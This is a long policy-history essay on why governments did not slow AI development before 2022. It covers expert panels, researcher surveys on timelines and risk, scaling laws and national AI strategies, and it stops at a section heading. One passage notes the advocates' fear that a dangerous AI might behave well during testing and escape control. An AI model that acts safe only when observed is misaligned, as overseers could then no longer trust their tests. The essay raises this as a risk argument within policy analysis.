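In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, convened a panel of 25 researchers to consider the field's long-term future. Horvitz and Selman published the interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (August 2009). The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". One working group suggested telling outsiders how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

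The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, chose the place partly because of that earlier meeting but denied that the situations were alike. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their experiments, after a rush of discoveries, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

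The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was. Its members were also not unanimous. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* cites a newspaper report that one of them, David McAllester, thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves.

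Horvitz's panel inspired the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a standing project at Stanford. Its first major publication, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016, a month before the White House concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Its panel of 17 specialists found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They reasoned that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future, and that each application still took years of specialised research. They warned that fear could lead to "missteps that slow AI's development or drive it underground", which would hold back work on safety too.

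Five of the 17 Stanford panellists, including the chair, Peter Stone, had also served on Horvitz's panel, so the two panels were not fully separate confirmations, though an official might have counted them that way. The Stanford panel also went further than its evidence when it wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". Nobody knew how to build such machines, which was a good reason to doubt that they were near but not that they were possible. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Stuart Russell expressed surprise that AI researchers would make such a claim about their own field.

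### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known sceptical remark came from Andrew Ng, who had sat on Horvitz's panel and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, which appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both problems, he said, might become serious in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

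Ng was talking about how useful the work would be as well as how likely the danger was. A participant in the online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* defended him by arguing that, without an advanced system to study, a researcher might spend years solving the wrong problem. Ng repeated the comparison in March 2016 and, according to Fortune (2016), did not mind if other people started a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

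The comparison depends on the danger building up slowly and visibly. Settlers on Mars could track their population and would have decades to act as it grew. Advocates feared that AI might go from harmless to uncontrollable within a few years, and that a dangerous system might behave well during testing. If they were right, the problem could need early work even if it was distant.

### What researchers said in surveys

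*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed ordinary researchers instead of relying on what a selected panel was willing to sign. The team wrote to all 1,634 authors they could reach from two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied in May and June 2016. Katja Grace, the lead author, later wrote about the reluctance to discuss slowing AI.

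Grace and her colleagues mainly asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years and an even chance within 45, or by about 2061. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's high confidence that broadly human-level AI would not arrive within 20 years, although Grace and her colleagues published their results seven months after the White House did.

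Respondents then had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and 20 per cent for "extremely good".

AI Impacts repeated the exercise between June and August 2022, in the months before ChatGPT's release. Of about 4,271 researchers, 738 replied (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

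| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% |
| Even chance of machines better at every task | 2061 | 2059 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Think society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% |

Four in five researchers did not reply, and those who worried most might have been more willing to answer. Grace and her colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving the subject out of the 2016 invitation. They also found that respondents differed only slightly from non-respondents in seniority, citations and country of origin.

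A worse problem was that the answers depended heavily on the wording. Respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every task gave an average forecast of 45 years, but those asked about every occupation, which is nearly the same question, gave an average of 122. Officials had reason not to base a law on a date that could move by 77 years with a change of wording. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a similar instability over time. When they resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents in 2019, the group's date for human-level AI had slipped from 2062 to 2076, though in so small a sample the change could have been due to chance.

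Oren Etzioni, another member of Horvitz's panel, ran a shorter poll in 2016 to test Bostrom's claims. He asked fellows of AAAI, a more senior group, when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts saw little threat, but the poll had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he was as worried as anybody.

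### Reading a 5 per cent risk

Readers could find a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome either reassuring or alarming. Those reassured could point out that the typical researcher in 2016 thought an extremely good outcome four times as likely, and that the 5 per cent applied only if human-level AI arrived, probably decades later. Zhang and her colleagues got a median of only 2 per cent from a similar question in 2019. Those alarmed could reply that one in twenty is an enormous risk for everyone on Earth to run. American nuclear regulators aim for less than one chance in 10,000 a year of serious damage to a reactor's core, an accident that would kill far fewer people.

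The median also obscures how much respondents disagreed. In 2022 a quarter of them put the risk at zero, while 48 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more, which pulled the mean up to 14 per cent. The estimates were inconsistent, too. When AI Impacts asked some respondents about human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked others about the same disaster caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was 10 per cent, even though that can't be more likely than the disaster from any AI cause.

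The answers to another pair of questions from 2016 come closest to the sceptics' position. Respondents read Russell's argument that a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would do harm in pursuing it. Seventy per cent thought the problem he described was at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought it was less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field. By 2022, before the boom, that share had fallen to 40 per cent. Hardly any of this reached policymakers as a demand, because nobody asked the respondents whether governments should slow AI down.

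### An expected-loss calculation

Advocates often argued that even a small chance of extinction outweighs the drawbacks of caution. The argument rests on multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. The example below is for a five-year slowdown that delays medical and safety benefits worth a million lives a year. The population is roughly that of 2016, the alarmed reader's 5 per cent comes from the surveys, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

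| | Alarmed reader | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that advanced AI kills everyone | 5% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths among 7.5 billion people | 375 million | 7.5 million |
| Share of the risk that the slowdown removes | One-tenth | One-hundredth |
| Expected deaths prevented | 37.5 million | 75,000 |
| Deaths caused by the delay | 5 million | 5 million |

The alarmed reader and the sceptic both calculated correctly, but only the alarmed reader's result supports a slowdown. A sceptic would first reject the 5 per cent estimate because it comes from people guessing about machines they had never seen, and because "extremely bad" might include outcomes short of extinction.

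The case for a slowdown depends just as much on the share of the risk it would remove, which no survey measured. At a 5 per cent risk, a slowdown breaks even if it removes just over one-hundredth of the risk, but at 0.1 per cent it would have to remove two-thirds. A sceptic could accept the 5 per cent figure and still object that slowing AI in 2016 would have removed almost none of the risk. If human-level AI was due in 2061, a five-year delay would have moved it to 2066, and safety researchers would have spent the extra years without the systems they needed to study.

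Many advocates would also count future generations, which makes the potential loss so large that almost any probability of it justifies action. Patrick Lin distrusted multiplying probability by loss for this reason.

### Nothing to measure

Officials had no quantity to limit in AI comparable to a car's speed, which police can measure and which crashes have shown to increase danger. Nobody could build AGI in 2016, so a law against building it would have restricted nobody, and a law against neural networks would have covered photo search and speech recognition. The Stanford panel concluded that regulating "AI" in general would be misguided because the word has no clear definition and the risks differ from one field to another. It preferred separate rules for cars, medical devices and so on, which is roughly what the United States already had.

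In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the Asilomar meeting, Selman explained why biologists had found restraint easier. Their experiments posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the public, and they could physically contain the experiments and ban certain ones. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the technologies inside them, such as face recognition or the software that lets a vehicle steer itself, because they had so many harmless uses.

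By then Selman no longer thought the field was moving slowly. He reported that a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds since 2009, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Deep learning had caused much of the change. Few researchers had predicted it, and many had given up on neural networks. But researchers had reached no consensus on how to respond, so even an official who noticed the change would have had no expert recommendation to slow down.

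### Language models change the evidence

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It had learned only to predict the next word in text from the web, but it could write a plausible page on almost any subject, and it could answer questions and translate a little. OpenAI, a leading developer, deliberately delayed releasing the full version until November, citing fears that people would misuse it for fake news and spam rather than fears of losing control of it.

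In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published what became known as scaling laws. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, data and parameters. If developers divide the computing power used in training, *C*, well between a bigger model and more data, the loss is proportional to *C* raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. The pattern held as computing power grew many millionfold.

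GPT-3 followed a few months later with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Given a few examples of a task in ordinary text, it could often continue correctly, whether the task was translation, arithmetic or trivia. The Stanford panel had written that each application needed years of its own research, but GPT-3 could pick up many of them from a paragraph. In 2016, the White House's advisers had listed this ability among the signs that general AI was approaching, but they had not settled how a government should respond.

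These results weakened the claim that there was no path towards AGI, because making models bigger was now at least a possible one. They also strengthened the case for regulating by computing power, because developers could use the scaling laws to calculate how it would affect performance before they spent the money.

The fall in models' loss did not show officials where to set a limit. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and no one knew at what loss a model would become dangerous. Particular abilities may also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are. A sceptic in 2020 could also point out that GPT-3 made childish mistakes and had no evident goals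 of its own.

### The forecasts and the record

Respondents to the 2016 survey also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. A decade later, some of those forecasts can be compared with what happened.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Reached by 2021 |
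| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Reached in 2025, by a developer's account |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems without help | 2059 | AI contributes to new mathematics by 2026; how far it works alone is disputed |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | Not reached by October 2026 |

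In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems from the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates. The best human score that year was 90. If DeepSeek's marking was fair, researchers had overestimated by about 25 years how long this would take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that leading models now outscore experts with doctorates on a demanding test of scientific questions.

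Researchers greatly underestimated how soon AI would progress in writing, programming and mathematics, and overestimated how soon it would be able to fold shirts. The Stanford panel, which doubted that superhuman robots were possible, expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon and traffic jams to become obsolete. Expert opinion in 2016 was therefore a poor guide to which abilities AI would gain first, and it underestimated progress in language, the field in which the boom began.

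In later surveys, researchers expected human-level AI sooner but did not consider it more dangerous. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, respondents still put the even-chance date at 2059. Those surveyed in 2023, after ChatGPT, put it at 2047, 12 years earlier, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Yet the median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports. If the sceptics had been complacent only because AGI seemed remote, they should have become more worried as the expected date drew closer.

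Opinion has moved further on the intelligence explosion that Horvitz's panel doubted. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The sample was not random, and the academics in it were more doubtful about explosive growth than the people at the leading companies, but it would have been hard to find such a group in 2009.

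This suggests that the officials of 2016 and some of their advisers were too confident in dismissing early dates, though it doesn't make them foolish, since a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong. Selman's slides had already described one surprise, the success of deep learning, and AlphaGo was another. CNA, an American research organisation, notes that most experts had expected a computer to need another 15 to 20 years to win at Go.

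### Waiting for proof

Advocates replied that their case had never depended on AGI being close. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, answered Etzioni by quoting Bostrom, who had written that his book did not claim "that we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough". Their case depended instead on the time needed to prepare. If solving the alignment problem takes 20 years and unmistakable signs of danger appear five years before the first uncontrollable system, a government that waits for the signs will be 15 years late. In a later exchange in MIT Technology Review (2016), Etzioni insisted that scientists should judge statements about AI risk on data, but no one can collect data on how often superintelligence destroys humanity, since that could happen only once.

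*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* makes the same case by citing a failed prediction. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, called getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and his co-authors compared research on safe AI to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house probably won't burn down.

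The comparison justifies a precaution, but one smaller than a slowdown. A sensible homeowner pays a small premium for fire insurance but does not move out of the house. Russell and his co-authors themselves said that a non-negligible probability would justify "a modest investment" in research, which is step 1 on the scale of requests. Most sceptics, including Horvitz's panel, had already accepted that step. To justify step 4, advocates needed either a higher probability or evidence that a slowdown would have only minor downsides.

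Sceptics also objected that such reasoning could justify restricting almost anything, because nearly any new technology could lead to disaster in some way that nobody can prove impossible. Bill Joy had already used much the same argument against nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Delay can also be risky. If Beckstead was right that advanced AI could help with other threats to humanity, slowing it also carries a small chance of catastrophe, so a rule against taking any such chance would prohibit both slowing AI and continuing at the same pace.

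Advocates could answer that AI was different from most technologies. Researchers in the field put the danger at several per cent in confidential surveys, the proposed cause did not depend on anyone's malice, and the worst outcome would leave no one to correct the mistake. Few technologies meet all three conditions. That makes AI a candidate for special caution, but it doesn't settle how much caution the evidence of 2016 could support.

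A conditional policy would have suited both sides better. Governments could have agreed in advance which results would trigger which measures, such as mandatory reporting of large training runs once a single system could handle many unrelated tasks, and independent testing once it could write working software. This would have required little if the sceptics were right, since the triggers would never have been met, and it would have given officials a plan in 2020 if they were wrong. The White House's advisers recommended tracking milestones, but the advocates did not press them to tie measures to those milestones.

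## The view that governments wanted AI to go faster

A government that had agreed to slow AI at a certain milestone would have had to keep its promise when it reached that milestone, with rivals close behind. Few governments gave any sign that they would do so. Between 2016 and 2021, Chinese, American and European officials published plans to get more AI sooner. If those plans reflect what states wanted, the advocates failed because slowing down meant giving up economic growth and military strength, and neither better evidence nor a better-drafted bill would have persuaded governments to do it.

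An official could believe the warnings and still refuse to slow AI development. A country that slowed down alone would immediately lose economic growth, and perhaps military strength. The whole world would share any gain in safety, and that gain might be small because developers elsewhere would keep working. A government could therefore reach the same decision as the sceptics of 2016, who doubted the danger, just because it doubted that its rivals would stop.

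### China's plan of July 2017

Five days after Musk asked American governors to regulate AI, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to lead the world in it. The plan called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, reach a world-leading standard in some technologies by 2025, and become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

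The plan's best-known figures are targets for the size of the industry, not state budgets. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030. The State Council promised to fund basic research and give small companies tax relief, but it expected most of the money to come from markets. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily well before the state set any targets.

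The State Council paid more attention to safety than one might expect. It wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and aimed to be able to assess and control its security by 2025. It also offered to study "robot alienation", which may refer to machines escaping human control, with other countries. But it wanted safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots written quickly, "to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology". It also told officials to use the media to build a consensus throughout society in favor of the healthy development of AI. Anyone in China who campaigned for a slowdown would have been contradicting that official message.

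### Britain and the European Union in 2018

The European Commission's strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published on 25 April 2018, called for public and private investment in AI to total at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission's own share was €1.5 billion over three years. It wanted Europe to catch up, estimating that private investors had put roughly €3 billion into AI there in 2016, compared with at least €12 billion in North America. On safety, the Commission promised ethical guidelines, but Metzinger's red lines were later dropped from them.

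Britain followed a day later with its AI Sector Deal, a package of nearly £1 billion from government and industry meant to put the country at the forefront of AI. Ministers had set aside £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, equal to about 1 per cent of the package.

The desire for growth did not stop the European Commission from seeking limits on AI. In April 2021 it kept its investment targets while proposing the AI Act, which would ban a few uses of AI and impose duties on many others. Governments that wanted more AI could therefore accept binding rules against particular harms, but none of them proposed to slow research.

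### Washington's order and guidance

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 11 February 2019. He called continued American leadership in AI "of paramount importance" to the country's economy and security. He told agencies to treat AI as a research priority, give researchers more access to government data and computers, and protect the American advantage from rival states.

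In his 2019 executive order on AI, Trump told agency heads to budget an amount for AI research appropriate to its priority, but he did not specify a sum. The next day, the American Action Forum's *What’s in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed the level of research spending among the biggest unsettled questions. The order mentioned safety mostly in connection with adoption. It directed agencies to reduce barriers to the "safe testing and deployment" of AI, and to protect privacy and civil liberties so that Americans would trust the technology enough to benefit from it fully.

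The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, 180 days to write guidance on regulating AI, but OMB took 21 months. In its January 2020 draft, OMB (2020) told agencies to avoid any action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". The director, Vought (2020), kept those words in the final version that November, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*.

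The word "needlessly" still allowed some regulation. Vought accepted narrow, evidence-based rules against "specific and identifiable risks". He forbade a precautionary approach that held AI to "an impossibly high standard" and made the country lose its lead. Agencies were to compare an AI system with what it replaced, so a self-driving car would not have to be perfect if it crashed less often than a human driver. They could also do nothing, or exempt companies from existing rules for a trial. Safety and security was ninth of the ten principles, though Vought did not say they were in order of importance.

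He also told agencies to consider harm unacceptable if its expected costs exceeded the expected benefits. An official who believed the 5 per cent chance of disaster in the researchers' surveys might have used that test to justify very strict rules, but the guidance focused on "narrow" AI, not AGI, so the question never arose. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* criticised the guidance for focusing on the argument that regulation should not hamper innovation and for not giving a broad account of the harms.

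### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its annual defence act of August 2018. It asked the commission for recommendations to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security, according to NSCAI's *Preface*. Congress also told the commissioners to examine risks and ethics, but it did not ask them whether AI should advance.

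Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was the vice chair. The other commissioners included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. All four companies sold computing services and stood to gain if the government bought more AI.

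Three members had already dealt with the advocates' fears elsewhere. Horvitz had chaired the sceptical expert panel of 2009, Moore had testified at Cruz's hearing, and Jason Matheny of CSET had worked at FHI. The commission reached its conclusions by consensus, so even Matheny, who came from the advocates' circle, did not dissent.

In March 2021, NSCAI's *Final Report* set out a plan to accelerate AI development. It called for the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and for non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. The commissioners also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by restricting exports of the equipment that makes them.

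Schmidt and Work argued for faster AI development because they thought China might overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote, "We should embrace the AI competition," and counted faster innovation among its benefits. They called the $40 billion they wanted for research a "modest down payment" and expected federal spending of hundreds of billions in the coming years. Advocates had warned since 2010 that competition would push developers to sacrifice safety for speed, but Schmidt and Work, who saw the same pressure, mostly welcomed it.

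NSCAI did address safety. Its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* acknowledged that existing systems were brittle, easy to attack and likely to fail in ways that were hard to predict. It recommended more research on robustness, an entirely new kind of testing, and a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every agency critical to national security. The commissioners' main reason was that soldiers would not use a system they could not trust, and Congress would not fund it. Safety of this kind helps AI spread, and it would justify holding back a faulty product but not research that was going well.

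NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), published that January, borrowed a basketball coach's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry", and warned that delaying adoption would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans", who might have to fight a modern enemy with outdated tools. This reverses the usual argument for precaution by treating delay as the risk. The argument is reasonable for a missile-defence system that works, but haste also puts the next generation at risk if a system might escape control.

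The advocates had a chance to challenge this reasoning, and largely worked within it. In September 2020 three safety organisations wrote to the commission. They were FLI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. GCRI, FLI and CHAI's *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) accepted that the United States should "seek to retain its commercial and military edge in AI". The three groups warned that this pursuit could lead to "reckless innovation", accidents, and wars that automated systems started by mistake. They asked for:

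- rewards within the Pentagon for putting safety ahead of speed;
- money for research on AI safety and ethics;
- talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies;
- human oversight of any AI with control over nuclear weapons;
- more attention to AGI in official forecasts, because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

Several of these requests have counterparts in the final recommendations. The commissioners wanted a public commitment that only humans could order the use of nuclear weapons, and talks with competitors about how AI might destabilise a crisis. They refused to seek a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, which they called "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States". NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* presents more general AI as one of several research frontiers.

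In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari reported that nearly all of the commission's partners agreed that investing more in AI was urgent. He also said the commission had met with anyone in the field who would make time for it. Even the groups that feared a catastrophe had not asked it to slow AI development.

| Plan | Goal | Money | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, July 2017 | Lead the world by 2030 | Industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030; no total state budget | Control of security risks, alongside rapid application |
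| European Union, April 2018 | Catch up with North America and Asia | €20 billion by the end of 2020, mostly not from the Commission | Ethical guidelines |
| Britain, April 2018 | Be at the forefront | Nearly £1 billion, public and private | A £9 million advisory centre |
| US order, February 2019 | Keep the American lead | No sum | Safe testing, public trust |
| US guidance, November 2020 | Avoid hampering innovation | None | Ninth of ten principles; focus on narrow AI |
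| NSCAI, March 2021 | Win the competition with China | $32 billion a year for research by 2026 | Reliability, as a condition of use |

These documents record ambitions, and spending was often more modest. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still urging Congress to reach $32 billion a year in spending on AI. A government convinced that AI would decide its future might have spent that much sooner. Companies provided most of the money that advanced American AI before the boom, so progress did not require much government enthusiasm as long as the government left them alone.

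### What the companies lobbied for

The companies had reasons to keep it that way, and they employed large staffs in Washington. Facebook and Amazon spent more on federal lobbying in 2020 than any other companies, at nearly $20 million and nearly $19 million, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. In Europe, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 612 companies and associations in 2021 that together spent more than €97 million a year lobbying on the digital economy.

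Those totals cover everything the companies lobbied on, including competition law, privacy, taxes and responsibility for what users post. American lobbyists have to disclose their total spending and the subjects they discussed, but not how much they spent on each, so nobody can say how much of Facebook's spending went on AI. The number of organisations that mentioned AI is a better guide. OpenSecrets, which analyses the disclosures, found 158 in 2022 and more than 450 in 2023. These figures count a company that raised AI once the same as one that raised it every week, but judging by the increase, AI was a minor subject in Washington until the boom.

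The clearest example of lobbying on AI before ChatGPT comes from Brussels. In 2022 European governments were discussing whether the AI Act should treat general-purpose systems, which people can use for many tasks, as high-risk. OpenAI had promised in its first plans to aggressively support all regulation, but that September it asked officials for less, in a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though people might put it to high-risk uses. *Time* magazine published the paper the following June.

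In this episode, a company resisted duties on its product, but no government was considering a slowdown that companies could have defeated. Lobbying probably does more to explain why particular rules were weak, as in the European expert group, than why nobody proposed reducing the pace. Companies also had influence that disclosure forms don't record. Four of NSCAI's 15 members worked for large technology companies, and Congress received their advice as that of an official body.

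### Slowing somebody else

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI. It intended to slow Chinese AI and so hold back China's military computing.

The department set its limit with two measurements. One was speed, which officials calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The other was how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, since training a large model requires thousands of them to work together. A company needed a licence to sell China a chip that scored at least 4,800 on the first measure and could transfer at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training large models, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992, just above the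 threshold. Its transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version called the A800, with the same processing speed and a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. The sale was legal because the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions. A year later the department rewrote the rule to cover chips like the A800. It had also restricted the machinery for making advanced chips, which was harder to replace. In 2017, China's State Council had named high-end chips among the country's weaknesses.

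Officials justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance, and did not cite the risk of losing control of AI. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. That went beyond what NSCAI had recommended the year before.

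The chip controls support the view that rivalry determined what governments would do. Officials slowed AI when doing so served American power, even though an American company would lose sales. Nvidia had warned in August that earlier licence requirements might affect about $400 million of sales in a single quarter. The controls also weaken the claim that officials had nothing to measure, since they could count and restrict chips.

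Legal and political obstacles, as well as a lack of motive, may have prevented a similar limit at home. The Commerce Department already had legal authority over exports, whereas a cap on training inside the United States would probably have needed a new law. Foreign companies have few employees and little electoral influence in American congressional districts, while a domestic cap would have restricted the country's most valuable companies and everybody who hoped to use their products.

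The advocates' donors may have contributed to the controls. They had funded CSET, which had studied China's dependence on foreign chips, and Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, was directing technology policy at the National Security Council when the controls came out. This doesn't prove that CSET's research shaped the controls. If it did, the donors helped bring about the one deliberate slowdown of the period, though its purpose also encouraged American companies to keep going.

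### Whether talk of a race created the race

The strongest reply to this view is that governments were not simply responding to an existing race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, made this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks* (2018), which distinguishes the danger of talking about AI as a race from the danger of running one. Even if no state is seriously racing, such talk discourages the slow, inclusive discussion needed to decide how to use AI well. It may also start a real race, because a government that hears its rivals describe AI as a contest has reason to prepare for one.

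An actual race would then reward developers who cut corners on safety, and might raise the risk of war. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that even winning the race would be dangerous if it concentrated power in a small group. They wanted governments and researchers to describe AI as a shared effort that would benefit everyone, and urged researchers not to repeat the language of racing.

The Cold War is a warning that a mistaken belief about a race can help to start a weapons programme that continues after the mistake is discovered. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union. By the autumn of 1961 American satellites had revealed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States. Washington still went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

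The AI plans show signs of the same process. In DigiChina's text, the State Council cites the strategies of "major developed countries" as a reason for China to seize the initiative. Four years later, Schmidt and Work cited China's plans as a reason for America to spend more. Both were describing something real, and in doing so gave the other side another reason to hurry.

Quotations like these can't show how much talk of a race caused the race, because two governments that wanted AI for their own purposes would also watch and cite each other. NSCAI said AlphaGo's victory at Go had shocked other nations into action, and companies were investing for profit whether or not there was a national strategy. The critique is more convincing about how governments thought about safety. Once officials had defined the problem as falling behind, a proposal to slow down sounded to them like a proposal to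 lose, and even FLI wrote to them about keeping America's edge.

GCRI, FLI and CHAI gave a more modest version of the reply. They reminded the commissioners that most analysts had failed to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union, and advised them to plan for a possible easing of tensions with China. If tensions can ease, they are a poor reason to rule out future cooperation on AI.

### A belief or an excuse

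Officials wanted faster AI before safety advocates approached them. In 1983, 17 years before the Singularity Institute existed, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence over ten years. Its supporters pointed to a Japanese project to build intelligent computers. In November 2014 the Pentagon announced a strategy for preserving its lead over China and Russia, and Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, made AI and autonomous machines central to it. By May 2016 China had a three-year programme to promote AI, the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* in CSET's translation.

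The kind of AI governments wanted also suggests that Bostrom's account of superintelligence did not inspire the race. Their plans dealt with drones, translation, image analysis, factories and hospitals. The American guidance concentrated on narrow AI, and the commission treated general AI as a research frontier, whereas one would expect strategies inspired by Bostrom to put AGI near the centre.

Before the boom, hardly anyone had asked officials to slow AI down, so the race does not look like an excuse they invented to turn the advocates away. In 2016, the White House gave reasons other than the race for setting aside the fear of superintelligence. When Cruz spoke that November of losing the lead to China and Russia, there was no proposal for a slowdown for him to resist.

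American officials became more fixed in this view. In 2016 Obama could still suggest that the United States restrain itself in cyberspace if others did the same, and the White House discussed AI mainly as a matter of research, jobs and public services. By 2021 a bipartisan commission was telling Congress that America had to win. The claim that no argument could have succeeded is therefore more plausible for 2021 than for 2016, when advocates had their best opportunity to ask for a slowdown.

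Governments also sometimes delay technologies they want. They value new medicines and aircraft for economic growth, and aircraft for war too, but they make companies prove that both are safe before selling them.

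## The view that legislatures act on visible, present harm

On this view, AI development did not slow because legislators have more problems than time and take up those whose victims they can see. Congress had debated a stronger drug law since 1933 without passing one. Then, in the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. The following June, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Anyone who wanted a similar rule for advanced AI before 2022 had no deaths to point to.

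### Policy windows and focusing events

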